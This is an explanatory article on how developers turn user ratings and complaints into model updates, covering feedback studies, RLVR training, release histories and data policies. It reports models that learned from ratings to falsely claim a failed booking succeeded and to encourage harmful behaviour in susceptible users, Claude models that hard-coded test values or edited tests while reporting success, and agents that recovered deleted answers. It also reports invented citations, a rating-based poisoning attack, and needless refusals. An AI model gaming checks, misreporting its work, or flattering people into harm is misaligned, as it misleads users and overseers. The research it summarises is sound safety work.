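It is harder to tell whether a bad result would now stop a release. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the June version to 0.901 for the main August model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with real users hadn't shown an increase in undesirable replies. That may have been reasonable, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but OpenAI had again given more weight to data from live users than to a bad result from another test.

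OpenAI still had commercial reasons to care about return visits. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent employees a memo listing goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### How noisy the feedback is

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply at that moment. They may have liked it because it was correct or kind, or because the model did something it should have refused to do. Researchers have looked for more informative feedback in what people type next, such as "that's wrong" or a request to label a chart's axis.

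In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that complaints were common in later turns but praise was rare. In larger samples, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised a model for going along with an improper request, so a developer who simply rewarded praise would encourage models to go along with more such requests.

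Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to prompts that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on the replies to prompts from WildChat. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's score on 80 short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on a benchmark of longer and harder requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely. Their method of detecting complaints also found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations they had labelled by hand.

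In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the complaint 89% of the time when shown it and 70% when not. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

A stronger AI judge then chose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A lab that relied on such a judge to select training data could discard many of the corrections its users had provided.

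The figures from real conversations are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a revision had fixed the problem. Agreement was much better in a second experiment on 2,000 replies with planted errors. There, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. Both experiments show that complaints contain useful information, but neither tested whether a new version would learn it, because no model was trained on the revisions.

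Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. That preference is worth remembering for this user but doesn't belong in the weights that all users share.

### Users who reward harmful replies

Random mistakes in ratings partly cancel out when a lab collects enough of them, but consistent mistakes do not, even if few people make them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their procedure was essentially a staged update without the review. In each round, the users rated conversations with the latest version of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, and the researchers trained the next version on the ratings.

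In one scenario, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, asked for support. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave higher ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

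Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. When they added standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the models scored better on the benchmarks. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better. In the booking scenario, though, the trained model replaced the lie with a subtler tactic and started to talk customers out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

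All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The background descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible, although the result also held without that cue. Still, the experiment shows why an A/B test can miss a serious problem. If an update harms 2% of users and those users rate it highly, the average rating goes up.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish that training on ratings was the cause, but they suggest that looking at averages would miss such harm. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

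### Planting false information through ratings

Some users may also give misleading ratings on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person could change what a model tells everyone else, using only prompts and ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 came from the attacker. The share of multiple-choice answers endorsing a false claim rose from 5% to 65% for a claim about an invented animal, and from 34% to about 81% for fake financial news. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check for regressions would probably not have revealed the attack.

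The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to counteract the attack because they are about other subjects. If so, having many honest users doesn't by itself protect a product.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At moderate volumes, the false claims about animals and markets didn't appear, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of answers contained them. Programming was a worrying exception, with the original 10% of malicious ratings producing insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers. These were small models without the filters a commercial developer might use, such as a check for hundreds of similar ratings from one account. An attacker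 with many accounts would be harder to detect.

Meta's decision to use reactions only for ranking candidate replies would limit this kind of damage too.

### Asking users better questions

Developers could also ask users for more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of feedback forms conducted with eBay. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback form. Twenty-four eBay specialists then evaluated a selection of the forms, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype.

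Many existing feedback forms would produce ambiguous data. When a reply contained both text and product listings, people disagreed about which part the thumbs applied to. Some people thought a thumb was only a vote and looked elsewhere to report something serious. Some forms offered unclear reasons for a rating, such as "being lazy", or asked for details about bad replies but not good ones. Some forms sent the rating before explaining how the company would use it.

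Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users generally preferred to five stars, and placing them directly below a simple reply. They suggest that a click should open a short list of optional reasons and a comment box, with a separate way to report harmful content, legal concerns or bugs. The bookkeeper could then give the monthly totals a thumbs-down, choose "inaccurate", and write that 03/04 means 3 April. This should be much more useful for training, because in Meta's early experiments, specific corrections helped a chatbot more than good-or-bad ratings did.

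About half of the participants also wanted preset reasons for praise, and suggested options such as "accurate and relevant text" and "liked the tone". OpenAI would have learned more about why people liked HH from ratings that separated these reasons. However, the 13 eBay users who tested the prototype were reacting to imagined problems, and the study did not train a model on their feedback. People who enjoy flattery might also sincerely tick "accurate".

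### Users as an alarm

Users exposed the April failure that their ratings had helped cause. HH had passed OpenAI's review, but people began complaining as soon as they got it. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the company had decided to withdraw it. Complaints like these are valuable because staff can read and investigate them. The same opinions are riskier as a reward signal, because training tries to increase the reward regardless of why users gave each rating.

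Users were worse at catching a fault that developed gradually. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been in use for about a month without OpenAI having to withdraw it, perhaps because the change was less obvious.

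OpenAI now also tests whether new models make fewer errors on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant reduced inaccuracies on these conversations by 37.3%. The main model in the August 2026 update then cut the error rate by roughly a further 60%. The grader checks a model's claims against the web, so a model can't pass this test by pleasing the person who complained.

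## 2025: turning reported failures into tasks with checkable answers

OpenAI checked facts in flagged conversations to test new models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a similar check part of training. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The checker can compare the attempt with a stored answer or run the model's code to see if it works. Training then changes the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

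The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and explained how it had trained the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned without imitating worked solutions. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor's. The researchers used no reward model for these questions because they had seen models learn to exploit one in long training runs. They also left out mathematical proofs, which were hard to check automatically.

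At the time, DeepSeek had hardly applied the method to real software. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, but testing each attempt took too long for large-scale training. Developers have since built far more of these tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 for coding agents, and Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000.

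The computing power used for post-training has also grown. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used more of it to post-train Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The algorithms have changed much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better tasks and data.

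### How attempts become a change in the weights

R1's training used group-relative policy optimisation, the method Meta later chose for its chat characters. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a reward model still did the scoring. For $G$ attempts at one prompt with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$, which measures how it compares with the others, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

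Suppose the model totals the bookkeeper's spreadsheet eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Training raises the probability of the text in the two correct attempts and lowers it for the other six, in proportion to these numbers. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

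If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the task teaches the model nothing. Total failure is common on hard tasks. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. Easy tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, found that the number of prompts the model answered correctly on every attempt kept rising during training. It drew extra prompts and discarded those on which the attempts all passed or all failed. The model then reached the same performance in fewer training steps.

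However, finding a useful group can take many attempts. If $p$ is the chance of success, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts before a task has produced at least one success and one failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

That is 3 attempts when the model succeeds half the time, and 100 when it succeeds 1% of the time.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) found another drawback of discarding groups that aren't mixed. On a hard task, most wrong answers are in groups where every answer failed, so their advantage is zero. Discarding those groups increases the average penalty for a wrong answer, to about 3.3 times its size for groups of eight and a 5% success rate. It hardly changes the average advantage of a correct answer, because the rare correct answers are almost always in mixed groups. Training then does more to discourage observed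 mistakes than to reinforce the rare correct answers.

When a task is too hard for the model, a developer can make it easier until the model sometimes succeeds. Discarding hard tasks would be a bad way to handle complaints, since people complain about what the model gets wrong. For the spreadsheet, the developer could use a file with three rows, add a hint to look for numbers above 12, or give partial credit for each correct monthly total. The developer would have to remove the hint later, because the bookkeeper's requests won't include one.

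Researchers have tried several versions of this idea. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) builds new tasks around a navigation agent's weaknesses, runs the agent five times on each, and trains it on those it solves two or three times. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder prompts more attempts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one failed attempt with an earlier correct answer, if there is one. In *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent that designs training tasks tracks the results of each one, so it can detect when the model has stopped learning from it.

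Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but one loses 0.02 for untidy code. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had failed outright. Without the division, its advantage would be only −0.0175. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company dropped the division for this reason.

### From a complaint to a training task

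Many coding tasks come from public repositories. On GitHub, an "issue" reports a fault and a "pull request" proposes a change to fix it. Together they can supply a problem and the tests for checking a new solution. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes more than 10,000 checkable environments built from real software issues. Alibaba also plants bugs in working code, writes a matching issue for each, and withholds the tests that trigger the bug so the model can't use them as a shortcut. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another project in which agents break a working system to create repair tasks.

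DeepSeek also starts from failures in use. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, employees and outside partners use the latest model in their normal work and can choose to send back sessions and feedback. For office tasks, DeepSeek builds imitations of the business software involved and recreates the conditions in which the model failed, so that it can replay the failure and train the model on it.

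For coding tasks, AI agents do most of the construction:

- One agent checks that the project runs in a container, an isolated environment for software, and chooses a starting point and a set of checks. Some checks fail before the work is done and must pass afterwards. Others pass at the start and must still pass at the end, which catches new damage.
- A second agent sets up the container and removes anything that would give away the solution.
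- Several other agents attempt the task, and an independent inspector looks for errors, unfair checks and ways to cheat.
- If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard.

DeepSeek also trains the model itself to write better tasks, with rewards for tasks that are correct and difficult enough.

All of this feedback comes from employees and partners. It is an inference that a developer would handle a complaint from the public in the same way. For the bookkeeper, the process might look like this:

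| Step | With the bookkeeper's spreadsheet | Described by DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Run the model several times and count how often 3 April ends up in March | Yes |
| Isolate the environment | Copy the file and imitations of the bookkeeper's tools into a container | Yes |
| Remove private details | Replace client names and amounts with invented ones | No, inferred |
| Write a checker | Compare the monthly totals with the correct ones | Yes |
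| Generate variants | Make files with other dates, layouts and currencies | Only in general terms |
| Hold some out | Keep some files for testing | No, inferred |
| Train | Run reinforcement learning on the remaining files | Yes |
| Test for side effects | Try the new checkpoint on American files and unrelated work | Only within coding tasks |

The choice of variants matters because the checker checks only the totals. If every file put the day first, the model could get a perfect score by always reading dates that way, so the developer would need to include files with American dates too. Some files should contain no date that shows which format the file uses. For those, the checker should reward asking the user, since a correct total would be a lucky guess. Cursor has another reason to generate variants, since it never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice.

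*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes a similar system for agents that operate a desktop computer. Within a fixed time after a failed run, the system would save the run's starting state and instruction and write a grader based on what went wrong. The paper gives no measurements from a working system.

### Which complaints a program can check

A failing test is the easiest complaint to turn into a reward, because the developer can run the test again. Once the model has learned to solve the existing tasks, the developer can create similar ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model began to get most of its training problems right, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it did for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. The model must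 then rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result.

Software can also detect a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but the final reward may hardly reflect the mistake. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, get an error from one of them, and still finish the job. To correct such mistakes, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with what it calls targeted textual feedback:

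1. Cursor finds the turn where the model went wrong and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the tools that are available.
2. The model recalculates the probabilities of what it would write next, now with the hint in view. The wrong tool becomes less likely and valid ones more likely.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint, for that turn only.

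For example, the model might choose the missing tool 60% of the time without the hint and 5% of the time with it. Training would then push the 60% down towards 5%, which moves the hint's effect from the prompt into the weights. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. Cursor doesn't say whether any of the hints came from user complaints, although it has separately trained Composer on live users' reactions.

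Cursor gives no figure for how much the hints helped. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. The score is strong for a much cheaper model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of the harder tasks.

Invented citations are only partly checkable. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic describes a user who asked for a paper about sugar with several references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would "invent credible scientific references", and the paper listed more than 20 works, many of which did not exist. A program could look up each title and penalise the missing ones, but a model could pass that check by citing real works that have nothing to do with the claim.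 A person or another model has to read each source to find out whether it supports the claim.

A complaint that the tone is dull has no correct answer to check a reply against, so developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "answers the question in the first sentence" and "avoids stock phrases". A second language model scores a reply on each criterion, and the scores can be added up to give a reward. Cursor uses rubrics to test how Composer handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that don't require edits. It also gives rewards for communication during training, but doesn't say how it grades that communication.

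A reply can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be dull, because the rubric covers only what its writer thought of. The grading model can also be biased or miss the problem. When DeepSeek used a model to compare replies for R1, it asked for four judgements per pair and shuffled the order of the replies, because position can affect the verdict. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected replies. These precautions don't help when the grader can't identify what the user disliked. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge often preferred the revision that had not fixed the user's complaint.

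Training a model for a long time on preference scores from another model can also lead to reward hacking, as happened with Meta's V12, so Guo and colleagues used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. They thought nobody had yet found a reliable way to reward tasks such as writing.

### When the model games the checker

Testing code is more reliable than having a model grade it, but a program can pass its tests without solving the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests to match its output. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It usually happened after the model had tried and failed several times to write a general solution.

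Anthropic's user testing missed the problem because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in training records, and Anthropic partly fixed it before launch. Anthropic also advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

While training Claude 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic studied the kinds of hacks it had seen in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to guide its countermeasures. It also measured hacking on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the task was to write a function that calculates integrals, but a test expected 0.152621 where the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, then added special cases that returned the expected values for all four tests. When the user told it not to hard-code anything and to report faulty tests, it still added a special case for the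 faulty test, and its response stated that all the tests had passed.

Claude Opus 4 also added a special case when it had no such instruction, but told the user that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction, it left the correct function alone and reported the faulty test. The updated system card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic corrected some earlier figures, gives these rates of hacking on the impossible tasks:

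| Model | Ordinary request | Told not to hard-code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |

The new models were much better at following the instruction, but without it they still cheated on half the tasks. The card's text says the instruction reduced Opus 4's hacking more than ninefold. That matches the old figure of 5%, but the corrected figure is 19%, which makes the reduction less than threefold. Some of the remaining hacks were elaborate. In one, Opus 4 wrote code that checked which test was running and produced the expected error only for that test.

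The problem persisted in April 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rates were 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20.0% with an instruction not to cheat, and that both were lower than for all previous models. Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 7% with such an instruction, so Anthropic had probably changed the test, and the figures from the two cards shouldn't be compared directly.

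More capable models can also find answers that developers thought they had removed. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python tool and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages, so DeepSeek restricted what each container could access.

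These shortcuts can raise the training score, so a developer who looks only at scores may mistake them for progress. Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find the shortcuts in Composer 2.5, as Anthropic had done with its classifiers. For a task built from a complaint, a developer would also need to check how the model got the right answer.

### Do the gains spread to other tasks?

There is some evidence that training a model on one kind of task also improves it at others, so a developer may not need a separate set of tasks for every kind of complaint, such as misread dates. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

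*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer more systematically. The researchers trained models in four domains and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model in the other three. In nine of the twelve combinations, the trained model did better than the base model. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain and raised the general reasoning result by 25.9 points. But training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the mathematics result by 4 points, and accuracy guarantees for transfer involving SQL stayed below 13%. How far a correction spreads therefore depends a lot on the subject.

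Training on checkable tasks doesn't reliably improve qualities like tone. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Training with an answer checker soon stopped improving open-ended replies, whatever the prompts, and further improvement required a reward model. The experiments used small models and single replies, so the results may not hold for agents that work for hours.

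DeepSeek similarly trained R1 with a first round of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning and a final round that included preference rewards. The final round raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its mathematics and coding scores changed less. However, DeepSeek had trained the reward model on comparisons made with ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from R1 learning to score well with that kind of judge.

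Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Some argue that it mostly makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt should rise, while the share it solves at least once in many attempts should stay about the same. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both rose during training, including on problems held out from training. This suggests that Composer learned to solve some problems it previously couldn't solve within the number of attempts Cursor allowed.

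## Late 2025 to late 2026: numbered updates that answer complaints

Raschka's example of learning through releases was OpenAI's step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders could see complaints and then a new version with fewer of those faults, but not what happened in between. OpenAI might have trained on the complaints, as Meta did with replies in the wrong language. Its staff might instead have read them and written new training examples, or the improvement might have come from unrelated research.

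The last column below shows what connects each release to feedback. "Training stated" means the developer said it used feedback in training, as OpenAI did about the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o version it withdrew in April 2025. "Fix stated", which is more common, means the developer said only that the update addresses a complaint. "Timing only" means that users complained and the next version was better, but nothing else suggests a link. The complaints come from the developers' announcements where those mention any, and otherwise from reviewers or, for GPT-5.2, from Raschka.

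| Update | Date | Complaint | Stated or reported change | Before and after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sept 2025 | Mixed Chinese and English, stray characters | More consistent language, better coding and search agents | Nine of twelve benchmark scores rose; no figure for language mixing | Fix stated |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | Not enjoyable enough to talk to | Warmer, better at following instructions | Sample replies | Fix stated |
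| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Unspecified things it couldn't do | Better use of long documents | About 30% to 70% on long-context tests | Timing only |
| GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | Needless refusals, preachy or "cringe" tone | Fewer refusals and disclaimers, plainer style | Made-up facts down 22.5% on flagged chats, with web search; sample replies for tone | Fix stated |
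| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Slow, hard to understand | Faster, friendlier | Reviewers' impressions | Timing only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Still slow | Faster, clearer, cheaper | Up to 30% faster | Timing only |
| GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 | Nov 2026 | Early testers of 6.2 reported loops and unfinished tasks | Better work from fewer tokens | Testers' impressions | Timing only |

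No update in the table reaches "training stated", and the faults people complained about are mostly the ones nobody published a number for.

### The GPT-5 series

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the first update, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), that it had "heard clearly from users" that a model should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. It made GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model that most people use, warmer by default and also worked on instruction following. In one sample conversation, a user asks for six-word answers only. GPT-5 agrees, then answers a question about summer travel with several sentences, while GPT-5.1 sticks to six words each time. OpenAI could easily have measured this improvement by having a program count words over thousands of such conversations, but the announcement gives only this one example.

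There is less evidence that GPT-5.2 was a response to complaints, and Raschka cited no statement from OpenAI saying it was. On the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Lambert recalled that the model's scores had risen from roughly 30% to 70% on long-context tests, which check whether a model can use information from very long documents. People wondered whether OpenAI had found a new algorithm. Users may well have complained about long documents, but a jump of that size looks more like the result of a research project than a quick response to feedback.

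OpenAI made the link to user complaints most explicit with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said "directly reflects user feedback". Users had found GPT-5.2 Instant preachy and too quick to refuse. When someone asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, for example, it began with a long account of what it couldn't do. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and the distance and started on the physics. In another comparison, the older model named the biggest baseball signing from the wrong off-season, while the newer one chose the right year.

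OpenAI measured accuracy in more detail than tone. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the new model's rate of made-up facts was 22.5% lower with web search and 9.6% lower without it. On questions about medicine, law and finance, the reductions were 26.8% with search and 19.7% without. The 9.6% figure is probably the better guide to what changed in the model's own knowledge, because some of the gain with search could come from better use of search results, which training can teach, or from a change to the search tool.

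OpenAI described the flagged conversations as a test and didn't say that it had also trained on them. If it did both, it would need to use separate conversations for each. The reduction in refusals may also have made the model less safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* points to safety trade-offs in the model's system card.

### DeepSeek, Claude Fable and GPT-6.2

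DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.1-Terminus as an update "addressing key user feedback". V3.1 had sometimes mixed Chinese and English or produced odd characters. In the announcement, DeepSeek promised "no more random chars", but in the model card, the technical description published with the weights, it claimed only to have reduced them. Neither document gives a rate for either fault.

DeepSeek published twelve benchmark scores for each version. The score rose from 31.3 to 36.7 on Terminal-bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, and from 30.0 to 38.5 on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. But the score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp fell from 49.2 to 45.0, and the model's rating on competitive programming problems dropped slightly. DeepSeek had changed the search agent's instructions and tools at the same time, so the search scores don't show how much the new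 weights contributed. DeepSeek also disclosed in the model card a fault in how some of the weights were stored, and promised to correct it in a later release.

For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, the complaints come from reviewers. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called the first Fable the most powerful coding model they had tested, but slow and hard to understand. They found Fable 5.1 fast and friendly. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), however, considered 5.1 slow in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and welcomed 5.2 as substantially faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster and that testers found it communicates more clearly.

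The model could have learned to write more clearly, but faster output is poor evidence of learning, because a company can run the same weights faster on better or less crowded hardware. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the update mainly as a gain in efficiency, with better results on demanding tasks from less generated text. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the models declared finished too early. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, GPT-6.2 changed between the testers' copy and the launch without getting a new number, though this doesn't establish that the testers' complaints prompted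 the changes.

Within a week, OpenAI also released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ChatGPT's main chat tab. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) lists gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research. These gains have little to do with loops or unfinished tasks. OpenAI probably just needed a model suited to ordinary conversation.

### How well the releases fit Raschka's description

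DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus is the clearest example of an update that answers complaints. Users reported faults, the developer said the update addressed them, and anyone can download both sets of weights and confirm that they differ. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant also fit, though the evidence is OpenAI's own account. There is less evidence for GPT-5.2, one of the two models in Raschka's example. The Fable and GPT-6.2 updates add little support, because a developer that improved its models in every respect would also fix some of the things people had complained about.

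Even the better cases support only part of the description. Raschka called the GPT-5 updates "curated", which seems right, because people at the company decided which complaints to act on. In *How we teach AI models*, the blogger leerob describes a process in which a team lists a model's quirks, such as starting too many conclusions with "Bottom line:", trains the model further with penalties for them, and runs an A/B test to see whether users prefer the result. The team might use a complaint to decide what to fix without training on any user's conversation. The model line would still have learned something from its users, but through the staff's judgement.

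### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A developer can also answer a complaint by changing the software around the model. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the first evening of the GPT-4o rollback. A developer can also change how requests are routed. GPT-5.1 Auto sends each request to the model that suits it best, so OpenAI could send spreadsheets to the slower reasoning model, which might give the bookkeeper the right totals. A tool that reads the whole date column before the model processes it could also correct the totals.

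To the bookkeeper, all of these look like a model that has learned to read dates. But if another company used the same model through OpenAI's developer interface (API), without the router or the date tool, the old error would still occur.

Anthropic made a fix of this kind in June 2026. The system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that safeguards would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make the model less effective on them, without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards had made the answer worse. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers,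 the separate programs that decide which requests to restrict.

So Anthropic responded to a complaint within days, without having to retrain Fable 5. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the model available again in July with further guardrails, which changed the product again under the same version number. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a benchmark score obtained with them in place may soon be out of date. A higher score the following month might only mean that the classifiers had become less strict.

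People can mistakenly blame the model when the software around it gets worse. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had gotten worse. Fortune reports that the complaints followed changes Anthropic had quietly made to the tool.

### Which conversations a developer may use

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says in general terms that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations, unless they opt out. Anthropic explains its rules in *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google explains its own in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

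| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May be used unless the user opts out | May be used if the user allows it | May be used while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Left out | Temporary chats | Incognito chats; raw files from connected services | Temporary chats; by default, audio and live video |
| When a user sends feedback | Whole conversation may be used, even after opting out | Whole conversation may be used | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats may be used, even with the setting off |
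| Business accounts and API | Not used unless the organisation opts in | Separate commercial terms | Not used for Workspace or the paid API, under 2025 terms |
| How long data is kept | No period given in its training policy | Five years if the user allows training; up to five years for feedback | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats seen by reviewers |

Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed training on consumer chats, with the user's permission, since 8 October 2025, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The same change introduced the five-year retention period. Separately, Anthropic may use conversations flagged in safety reviews to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

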